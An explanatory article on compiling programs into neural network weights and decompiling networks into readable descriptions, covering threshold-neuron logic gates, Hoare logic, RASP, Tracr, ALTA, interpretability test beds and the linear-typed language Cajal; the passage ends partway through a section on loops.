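# Compiling programs into neural networks, and whether trained networks can be described formally

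## What does it mean to turn a program into a neural network, or a network into a program?

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small, nearly identical units. Its weights, a list of numbers, determine what it computes. Developers normally get the weights by training, in which an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Compiling a program into a network means working out the weights from the program by rule, without training, so that the network computes what the program computes. Decompiling means turning a network's weights into a program that a person can read. Compiling is well understood for small programs. Decompiling has worked for small networks on simple tasks, but nobody has done it for a large language model.

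### Neurons as logic gates

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the total is

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron can act as a logic gate, as Benson showed in *Embedding boolean circuits in a neural network* (2026). With inputs A and B, it computes AND if z = A + B − 1.5, and OR if z = A + B − 0.5.

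| A | B | A + B − 1.5 | AND | A + B − 0.5 | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

NOT needs a negative weight, as in 0.5 − A > 0. When A is 0, the total is 0.5 and the output is 1; when A is 1, the total is −0.5 and the output is 0. Infinitely many other weights and biases would give the same gates, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, where they use a bias of −1 for AND and 0 for OR.

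Exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single threshold neuron can compute it. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, such a neuron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it must output 0 on (0, 0), so b ≤ 0. It must also output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so it is also positive. The neuron therefore outputs 1 on (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

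Three neurons can compute XOR, which is true when "A OR B" is true and "A AND B" is not. The first neuron, h₁, computes A OR B, and the second, h₂, computes A AND B. The third takes both outputs and computes h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0, where the weight of −1 on h₂ implements the NOT.

| A | B | h₁ (OR) | h₂ (AND) | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
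| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The course text *Building Logic from Neurons* gives an algorithm for turning any truth table into a network. The algorithm assigns one neuron to each row whose output is 1, chooses weights so that the neuron responds only to that row, and joins the neurons with an OR. For XOR, this gives A − B − 0.5 > 0 and B − A − 0.5 > 0, joined by an OR gate, which is a different network from the one above but has the same truth table. The algorithm is a very small compiler, since it takes a logical specification and produces weights. It can be wasteful, because a table with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows.

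### Layers, training and transformers

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the XOR network, h₁ and h₂ form the first layer and the output neuron forms the second. If W is the table (matrix) of a layer's weights and b is the list of its biases, the layer computes f(Wx + b) from its inputs x, where f is the simple function that each neuron applies to its total.

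A person picked every number in the XOR network, but gradient training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a measure of the network's error on examples. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. This doesn't work with the sharp threshold because its output is flat on either side of zero, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on the error. Trained networks therefore use functions with a slope, such as the ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

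*Compiling to Linear Neurons* (2026) describes training as an indirect style of programming that solves previously unsolved problems but gives programmers no obvious way to include an algorithm they already know. Training can also miss a solution that exists. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) cites as an example the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Springer and Kenyon found in 2021 that a minimal network can run the game exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn to do so.

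The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and passes these vectors through alternating attention and MLP layers.

The vector at a position starts as an encoding of the token there. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original encoding and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all the layers pass information to one another.

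An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, mixes information from those positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin) gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where a head at "it" could usefully take information from "chicken".

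An MLP layer (short for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time. It is a small two-layer network of the kind described above, with the same weights at every position. In the original transformer, the vectors had 512 numbers and the MLP's hidden layer had 2,048 neurons, so each MLP layer had about 2.1 million weights.

### Compilers, decompilers and the meaning of a program

In ordinary computing, a compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into another form that computes the same thing, usually the binary instructions a processor runs. A decompiler works back from the binary towards readable source. This is harder because the binary generally lacks variable names and comments, which the processor doesn't need.

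Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, its architecture to the machine that runs the binary, and the values passing between its layers to the contents of memory. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer networks in this way. The comparison is a good one, except that a trained network has no source code. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that software engineers go from a goal to source code and then to a binary, while training goes more or less directly from the goal to the network. A decompiler for trained networks therefore has to produce a program that nobody wrote, and there may be no short one.

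In *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark call turning a program into a network encoding and the reverse decoding, and they treat encoding as easier. The gates illustrate why, since infinitely many sets of weights implement the same gate. A compiler can choose a tidy set, but a decompiler has to work with whichever set training produced. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), until 2026 people compiled programs into networks only by hand or with mechanical tools such as Tracr, which translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights.

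A translation is correct only if it preserves what the program means, so "means" needs a definition. Computer scientists distinguish the syntax of a language, the rules for which texts count as programs, from its semantics, an account of what those programs do. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled a language whose designers had made the syntax rigorous and left the semantics informal, and the idea of supplying the semantics through axioms, as Euclid had done for geometry. The result was a paper of 1969. There Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P {Q} R for the statement that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes. Rules then say how such statements combine. If P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R both hold, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R holds for the two programs run in sequence. (The project of proving things about programs is older: Leroy (2021), in *How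 can we reason about software?*, begins its history with a paper by Alan Turing from 1949.)

Hoare's own example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets r to x and q to 0. Then, as long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3, so 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. Hoare proved that x = r + y × q at the end for all non-negative whole numbers. The equation is true at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the sum doesn't change. The equation therefore still holds when the loop stops, which happens only once r is smaller than y. The formal proof has twelve lines and covers infinitely many inputs. It does not establish that the program stops, as Hoare acknowledged, and with y = 0 the program runs forever.

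### An exact program that nobody can reason with

Hoare's paper opens with the claim that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be found from its text by deduction. The same is true of a trained network. Its weights and architecture are a complete and exact program. This program is a very long list of multiplications and additions, with a few simple fixed functions in between. The file is enough to run the network on any input, but nobody can read the list for a large network and work out what it will do in general.

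Trained networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. By 2022 the largest language models had hundreds of billions of weights. But operating systems are very large too, as Olah remarks, and engineers often manage to understand them from the binary. The deeper difficulty is that a weight means nothing by itself. Olah compares it to the line y = x + 5, which is uninformative to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. In the XOR network, the weights attached to h₁ make sense because h₁ stands for "at least one input is 1". Nobody has labelled the neurons of a trained network, and many of them respond to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Even when a trained network computes something like AND, it may not have a neuron dedicated to it. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards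 Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that networks compute logical expressions through codes spread across many neurons.

The problem matters for AI safety because testing covers only the inputs that testers try. Elhage and colleagues observe that developers and users keep discovering new capabilities of large models, including harmful ones, even years after training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that finding out how models operate "seems like a task of overriding importance". For example, a neuron with 300 inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 when x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₀₀ − 299.5 > 0 and 0 otherwise. Of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible input combinations, only the one with all ones gives an output of 1. A billion random tests would almost certainly produce only zeros, but anyone who reads the formula can see the exception. An equally good description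 of a language model might reveal behaviour on inputs that no tester would think of.

Such a description would have to be faithful, meaning it matches the computation inside the network as well as the network's usual outputs. The two XOR networks give the same output for every possible input, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart. However, switching off h₂ in the OR-and-AND version turns it into an OR gate, while switching off the second neuron in the row-by-row version leaves "A and not B". Someone with the wrong description would predict every output of the unedited network correctly but get the effect of the edit wrong.

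A useful description of a network would also have to be short. The raw weights and a full table of inputs and outputs both describe a network exactly, but neither helps a reader understand it. Olah values source code because its length does not grow exponentially with the size of the input, as a table's does. But he expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, so a good description of a language model might still fill many volumes.

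Finally, people must be able to deduce things from the description. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (an informal program written for human readers). Pseudocode would be readable, but guaranteeing, for example, that a certain output never occurs would also require rules for deducing this from the pseudocode.

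### What a calculus is

A notation with rules of this kind is a calculus. Differential calculus, which gradient training depends on, is one of many examples. It is a notation for rates of change, with rules for working them out. Hoare's P {Q} R notation, with its rules, is another calculus. A calculus for neural networks would be a notation for what a network computes, with rules for combining descriptions of the parts and for deriving properties of the whole.

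The lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, is an example of a very simple calculus. It has a notation for functions and one central rule for applying them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus*, the expression λx[x² − 2x + 5] stands for the function that takes a number x and returns x² − 2x + 5. Applying it to 2 means replacing x with 2 throughout x² − 2x + 5, which gives 4 − 4 + 5 = 5. Because the function is written out, we can also reason about it without running it. For example, x² − 2x + 5 equals (x − 1)² + 4, and the square of a real number is never negative, so the result is at least 4 for every real x.

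The lambda calculus treats a function as a rule rather than a set of input-output pairs, so "add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1" are different rules, though they always give the same result. Faithfulness requires this distinction. The encyclopedia also notes that no general method can decide whether two such rules are equal, even though the notation is compact and exact.

In Hoare's programs, the statement r := r − y always subtracts exactly y from r, but a description of an attention head or an MLP layer in a trained network may be only roughly right. Rules for combining such descriptions must therefore also track their errors. If each of 96 layers matched its description on 99% of inputs, and the failures were independent, all 96 descriptions would hold on only about 38% of inputs.

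## How does a compiler turn source code into transformer weights?

Researchers compiled programs into neural networks long before transformers existed. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, proved that a network with fewer than 100,000 neurons can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Their network is recurrent: its neurons feed their outputs back to one another at every time step, so it can keep computing for as long as the program needs. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, described NEL, a high-level language for such networks with data types, flow control and subprograms. A compiled NEL program computes exactly what the source does, in the same computation time. Siegelmann (1994), in *Neural Programming Language*, proposed training the compiled network further, so that a programmer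 could supply the known part of a solution and the network could learn the rest. Neto, Siegelmann and Costa (1998), in *Implementation of Programming Languages with Neural Nets*, pursued a similar aim with networks that combine programmed modules with modules that learn.

Gruau, Ratajszczak and Wiber's *A Neural compiler* describes a working compiler for Pascal, then a common programming language. The compiler first translates the Pascal program into instructions for growing a network from a single cell. Some instructions divide a cell in two, while others cut a connection or set a weight. One short list of instructions grows a network that computes XOR, and repeating the list grows one that computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. The finished network can't grow while it runs, so its memory is fixed, and the programmer usually has to state in advance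 how deeply a procedure may call itself. Gruau and colleagues hoped that compilers would let people manage billions of neurons as easily as they managed billions of bytes of memory, on personal computers that could also learn.

### RASP, a language for transformers

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information can move between positions only through attention. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language designed around these limits. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and the built-in variable `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

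Elementwise operations work on each position separately. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. These operations correspond to MLP layers, and a large enough MLP can approximate almost any of them.

Moving information between positions takes two operations. `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as having the same token. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head, where `select` determines which positions the head attends to and `aggregate` determines what it retrieves from them. To reverse a word, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and aggregates the token there. On "hey", position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0, which gives "yeh". Each position selects only one position, so the average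 is the token at that position.

A third operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position selects. If each position in "hello" selects every position with the same letter, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP doesn't need this operation, since programmers can build it from the others. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers can repeat a step only a limited number of times.

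A RASP program also gives an estimate of how large a transformer its task needs, because each `aggregate` requires an attention head in a later layer than anything it depends on. Weiss and colleagues estimated sizes for eight tasks and trained transformers of those sizes. The best of four transformers per task reached more than 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth. Removing a layer cut average accuracy at reversing from 99.9% to 23.1%, but accuracy at sorting fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller sorting network had apparently learned to count how often each token occurred, which the program doesn't do. Counting is enough to sort a sequence when there are few possible tokens. A RASP program therefore describes one way a transformer can do a task, which may not be the method it learns in training.

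### From RASP to weights

Weiss and colleagues left the last step, producing the weights, for others. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied it with a compiler that takes RASP programs and emits the weights of a standard transformer, except that it leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". The program needs three lines:

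```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. In the second, each position selects itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

Tracr first traces the program to find which operations depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `fraction` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.

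The compiler then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length before compiling. With inputs of at most three tokens, `fraction` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiler needs these values because it stores most variables in categorical form, with one direction in the residual stream for each possible value. The direction for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0. A numerical variable instead has a single direction, which holds its value as a number.

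Next, Tracr translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLPs. If the inputs and outputs are categorical, the MLP is a lookup table, and if they are numerical, it approximates the function in small steps. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.

The head has to turn a yes-or-no selection into proportions. A transformer converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into proportions with a function called softmax, which gives position j the share

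e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and all others 0. Since e¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³ and e⁰ is 1, n selected positions each get almost exactly 1/n of the attention, and the others get almost none. These shares always add up to 1, but a RASP program may select no positions. Tracr therefore requires a marker at the start of every input and can give it a score of 50, so that the marker receives nearly all the attention when nothing else is selected and nearly none otherwise.

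The compiler now assigns the parts to layers. An operation must come after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP layers must alternate. Finding the smallest network is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb that give a correct but sometimes oversized arrangement. It also gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all the others, so changing one variable doesn't affect another. Tracr then describes the network in an intermediate language called Craft, which is like assembly language in ordinary compiling. Finally, it converts this description into weight matrices.

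The network for the fraction program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `fraction`. The table shows what each layer adds to the stream for the input "x a c x", leaving out the start marker.

| Stage | Writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | token and position | x, 0 | a, 1 | c, 2 | x, 3 |
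| Attention 1 | nothing | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `fraction` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | – | – | – | – |

At the last position, the second attention layer averages 1, 0, 0 and 1, which gives 1/2. The first attention layer does nothing because the program starts with an elementwise operation, while the architecture always starts with attention. The final MLP also does nothing because the program ends with the averaging step, while the architecture always ends with an MLP.

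Not everything in RASP compiles directly. RASP lets a programmer combine two selections with "or", but an attention head has trouble doing so. Suppose a head adds up the scores for two conditions, so that a position meeting both conditions gets 200 and a position meeting only one gets 100. Softmax then gives nearly all the attention to the positions that meet both, so the head computes "and". Lindner and colleagues proved that, outside special cases, no choice of weights for a single head of this kind gives "or" when the conditions concern separate variables. The programmer can avoid this problem by first merging the variables into one whose values are pairs of the old values. The merged variable has many more values, since two variables with 10 values each become one with 100. With rewrites like this, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper.

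Other limits are harder to avoid. Many parts of a language model work by making some next tokens slightly more or less likely, and RASP has no way to express this. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

### Compressing a compiled network

Tracr's networks are wasteful because they reserve separate directions for each variable in every layer, even layers that don't use it. Trained networks instead store features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks to study how this overlap arises when every feature is known in advance.

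They kept all the compiled weights fixed and trained one new matrix. The matrix compresses each vector into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to the residual stream, and its transpose expands the vector again whenever a layer reads. Training gave equal weight to differences between the final outputs of the original and compressed networks and differences between their outputs at each layer. The second penalty was meant to make the compressed network follow the same steps as the program.

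The fraction network still worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, but got worse below that. Lindner and colleagues looked inside a version with 8 dimensions. The three most important variables ("this token is x", `is_x` and `fraction`) mostly had dimensions to themselves. The network no longer had directions for "a", "b" and "c", since the task never requires telling these tokens apart. The position numbers were in superposition. They can share dimensions with little interference because each position has only one number, so two are never active together. These results agree with earlier work on smaller networks. A newer finding was that `is_x` overlapped with the input direction for "x", presumably because the two carry the same information.

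The second test used a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller, which gives its place in the sorted list. With 30, 10 and 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. An attention head then moves each number to its place. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer matched those of the original. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed at about 0.8.

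The mismatch came from the variable for the target place. The compiled network stores it in categorical form, with place 2 out of 0, 1, 2 and 3 written as (0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed network seemed to store it as a number along a single direction. Its outputs were still right, but the source program no longer accurately described how it produced them. This happened even though most of the weights were frozen and training directly penalised departures from the original. Ordinary training imposes neither restriction, so a network that produces the same outputs as a known program could easily work differently.

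### Loops, and what training finds

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops. An ALTA program describes one attention layer and one MLP layer, and the compiled transformer applies them repeatedly with the same weights. The programmer can set a stopping condition so longer inputs get more passes. Researchers call a transformer that loops this way a Universal Transformer.

One of their programs computes parity. Each position starts with its own digit and a note of whether it has finished, and only the first position starts as finished. On every pass, an unfinished position checks its left neighbour. If the neighbour has finished, the position replaces its own digit with the XOR of the two and marks itself finished. The input 1, 0, 1 takes two passes:

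| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, finished | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 1, finished | 1, finished | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 1, finished | 1, finished | 0, finished |

The last position ends at 0 because the input has an even number of 1s. An input of N digits takes N − 1 passes, and the weights are the same whatever N is.

ALTA also makes the MLP layers smaller. When a function has several inputs, Tracr's lookup table covers every combination of their values, and the number of combinations can become very large. ALTA uses if-then rules that involve only the relevant variables, and a variable keeps its value if no rule applies to it. One rule for computing parity is "if this position is unfinished, its left neighbour is finished, the neighbour's digit is 1 and this digit is 0, change this digit to 1".

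Each rule takes one hidden neuron, built like the AND gate in the previous section. The neuron has a weight of 1 on each of the four conditions and a bias of −3, so its total is 1 if all four hold and 0 or less otherwise. Its outgoing weights subtract 1 from the direction for the old value and add 1 to the direction for the new one. The parity program needs seven rules. A much larger program, for the SCAN task, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons.

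The compiled parity network made no errors in tests on inputs of up to 40 digits, and a compiled addition network made none on sampled numbers of up to 50 digits. Another compiled network correctly translated every command in the SCAN dataset into a sequence of actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Shaw and colleagues also compiled an interpreter for SUBLEQ, a language that has only one instruction but can express any program if memory is unlimited.

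Ordinary training did much worse on the same tasks. Shaw and colleagues trained eight versions of a transformer on parity, with inputs of up to 20 digits, and all eight were perfect at those lengths. But they got only 49% to 65% right on longer inputs, and 48% to 52% on inputs with more than twenty 1s, which is about what guessing would achieve. Some of the trained networks had enough layers to run the loop on every training example, so lack of depth can't explain why those networks failed to learn it.

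Their errors resembled those of a different program, which counts the 1s with a single attention head and then looks up whether the count is odd or even. If no training example has more than twenty 1s, the training data doesn't determine the lookup entry for 21. Such a network can still handle a longer input that contains twenty 1s or fewer, which explains the results above 50%.

To find out where learning went wrong, Shaw and colleagues next trained the MLP layers on the intermediate steps of known programs and compiled the other weights. A network trained this way on the loop was 100% accurate on inputs longer than 20 digits. A version of the loop that refers to numbered positions, instead of "one to the left", was 52% accurate because training never involved position 21 or beyond. The counting program was 78% accurate, but only 50% on inputs with more than twenty 1s.

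These results were predictable without any training. Shaw and colleagues removed the parts of each program that were never used on the training examples, and checked whether what remained still worked on longer inputs. Only the loop that refers to "one to the left" still worked. They also proved that if a program contains parts that are unnecessary for a training set, some weights of the compiled network can change freely without affecting any output on that set. The training examples therefore can't determine those weights, even though they might matter a great deal on other inputs.

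Training favoured the counting program over the loop, even though the loop has the shorter description, at least if length means the number of rules. The loop has 7 rules, and the counting program, cut down to what the training data used, has 31. Shaw and colleagues suspect that training favours methods that need few layers, and the counting program needs only one.

As with the Game of Life, training on SCAN failed to find a solution that is known to exist. The compiled network needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with between 2 and 256 layers in each of their two halves, an encoder for the command and a decoder for the actions. All of them fitted the training data, but they got between 1% and 13% right on the hardest tests, and extra layers didn't help. The compiled and trained networks are not exactly comparable, because the compiled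 one has only an encoder.

### Compiled networks as test beds

Interpretability researchers can use compiled networks to test their tools, even if training would never produce such networks. There is usually no independent way to check a tool's explanation of a trained network, but an explanation of a compiled network can be checked against the source program. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without compiled networks to developing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Arthur Conmy and colleagues have since used Tracr to test ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, which are the sets of parts in a network that carry out particular tasks.

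Testing a tool properly takes many networks, and RASP programs are hard to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled weights. The researchers tried using language models to write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, got only 57 of 101 right with five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. The researchers wrote the missing programs by hand. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses compiled networks as training data for a decompiler.

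The main objection is that compiled networks are much too tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own directions, so there is no superposition. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), findings from them may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. A tool could pass a test on a Tracr network by reading variables off the residual stream one direction at a time, but that method would fail on a trained network.

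Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that Tracr networks are a poor basis for developing new methods, but defend using them for testing. They argue that a method that can interpret a trained transformer should also work on a compiled one, so failure on a compiled network is informative even if success is not. This is reasonable for most methods, but Lindner and colleagues point out that some might rely on properties that only trained networks have. For example, a method for separating overlapping features has none to separate in a Tracr network.

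Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted transformers with both realistic weights and known circuits. For *InterpBench*, they trained 86 transformers to follow specified circuits, 85 of which came from Tracr. They matched each part that the Tracr network uses to a part of a new, larger network. Then they ran both networks on one input, replaced the activity of a matched part in each with its activity on a different input, and trained the new network to respond to the swap as the Tracr network did.

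This was not enough by itself, because the unmatched parts of the new network could still perform some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped the activity of unmatched parts too, and penalised any change in the output. The weights of the resulting networks were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which an earlier comparison had found to be about as good. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. The ranking may depend partly on how the networks were made. Subnetwork probing, unlike ACDC, relies on gradients, which measure how much small changes affect the output. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, perhaps because training had continued until the networks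 matched their circuits perfectly.

The intended circuits, which serve as the known answers, may also be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set the activity of unmatched parts to zero, instead of swapping in activity from another input, the outputs did change, although many researchers consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test. The networks are also very small, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in them won't give faithful results on leading language models. Success on these networks is weaker evidence of how a method will do on a language model, which performs a great many tasks with the same weights.

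## Can whole programming languages be compiled, and with a proof of correctness?

Tracr and ALTA compile small languages made for transformers. Two newer projects go further. Cajal is also a very small language, but its designers proved that its compiler is correct for every Cajal program. The AI company Percepta built a transformer that runs programs written in C, an ordinary programming language, but its announcement includes no such proof.

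### Programs as matrices

A layer with no bias and no ReLU multiplies its input by a matrix W. This makes it a linear map, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. If W turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (4, 1), it must turn (3, 5) into 3 × (2, 0) + 5 × (4, 1) = (26, 5). A compiler can therefore build a linear map just by working out what a program does to a few basic inputs and writing the results into the columns of a matrix.

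*Compiling to Linear Neurons* presents Cajal, a language in which every function compiles to a linear map. Most languages can't be compiled this way, because a program that uses its input twice can multiply it by itself, and doubling the input then quadruples the output. Cajal prevents this with linear types, which require a program to use each variable exactly once when it runs. For example, "if x then False else x" always gives False, but Cajal rejects it because it uses x in the test and again in the else branch. It accepts "if x then False else False", which gives the same result.

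Cajal represents true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). A single number for each would not be enough. If true were 2 and false were 5, a function that always returns true would need a weight w with 2w = 2 and 5w = 2, which is impossible. With two numbers, both this function and NOT have simple matrices:

```
NOT        always true
0  1       1  1
1  0       0  0
```

The first column is the output for true and the second is the output for false, so a function from booleans to booleans takes four numbers. A function that turns one such function into another takes 4 × 4 = 16 numbers, and a function between functions of that kind takes 16 × 16 = 256, so elaborate programs soon need very large networks.

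Cajal handles an "if" statement by mixing the results of its two branches. If the condition is (p, q), the output is p times the first branch's result plus q times the second's. A condition of (1, 0) gives exactly the first result, while (0.8, 0.2) gives mostly the first with some of the second. Running only one branch would make the output switch as abruptly as a sharp threshold, so gradient training couldn't improve the part of the network that produces the condition.

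### What the theorem covers

The correctness theorem applies to complete programs that produce true or false. The compiled network outputs the vector for a given value if the program evaluates to that value, and outputs something else if it does not. The second condition is necessary because a useless compiler that turned every program into the same vector would satisfy the first.

The proof follows the steps of a program's execution. The hard step is applying a function to an argument. Cajal's definition substitutes the argument into the function's body, while the network multiplies a vector by a matrix that the compiler computed from the basic inputs alone. The two results agree on every other input only if the function is linear, which the typing rules guarantee. The researchers also proved that every Cajal program stops, whereas Hoare's proof about division did not show that the division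 program stops.

A further theorem covers programs that receive inputs from elsewhere, as long as those inputs are vectors that the compiler itself could have produced. A trained network might not meet this condition and could, for example, supply (1.3, 4.7) where the program expects true or false. The researchers think a weaker theorem might cover approximate inputs. They consider it a more serious gap that the theorems don't address learning, since people will want to join a compiled part to an untrained part, train the whole, and have it learn its task. Nobody can predict exactly how a nonlinear network will learn, so the researchers tested this with experiments.

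### Joining programmed and trained parts

In the first experiment, a network receives an image of a handwritten digit. It should return the image unchanged if the digit is a 1, and an image of a 1 otherwise. The researchers programmed the "if" and the copying, and trained the network to recognise and draw a 1. For comparison, they trained an ordinary three-layer network with the same number of trainable weights, 627,200. They tried 16 combinations of training settings, with five random starts for each.

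The ordinary network typically learned to produce the same picture of a 1 whatever the input. The programmed network learned to return 1s almost unchanged, and did consistently better for a given amount of training or data. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "if", because the programmed network also had a ready-made path for copying, which the ordinary network failed to learn. The researchers accept that some ordinary network could probably do the task.

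Knowing the program also helped the researchers fix a mistake. The network failed to return one image of a 1 that looked rather like a 2. They inspected the output of the part that recognises 1s and found it had rejected the image. When they overrode that output, the network returned the image. They then fixed the problem by training the network with an added penalty for errors at that point.

The second experiment used pairs of digits, and the network had to answer yes if both were even or both were odd. The researchers compiled this comparison and joined it to two trainable digit readers. Another version kept the readers but used a random, trainable matrix in place of the compiled comparison. This version did slightly worse than the compiled versions and better than an ordinary network, so the benefit came partly from the network's layout and partly from the compiled program.

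### Adding loops to Cajal

*Compiling to recurrent neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) extended Cajal with whole numbers and a loop that repeats a step n times. For example, a program that starts with true and applies NOT n times outputs true when n is even. It compiles to a recurrent network that starts in the state (1, 0), which represents true, and multiplies its state by the matrix for NOT at each step, giving (0, 1), then (1, 0), and so on.

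Gradient training can't adjust n directly, since there is no number of steps slightly above 2. The compiler therefore represents n as a list with 1 in the place for n and 0 everywhere else, so that 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, …). If M is the matrix for one step, v is the starting state and the list is x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the output is

x₀v + x₁Mv + x₂M²v + …

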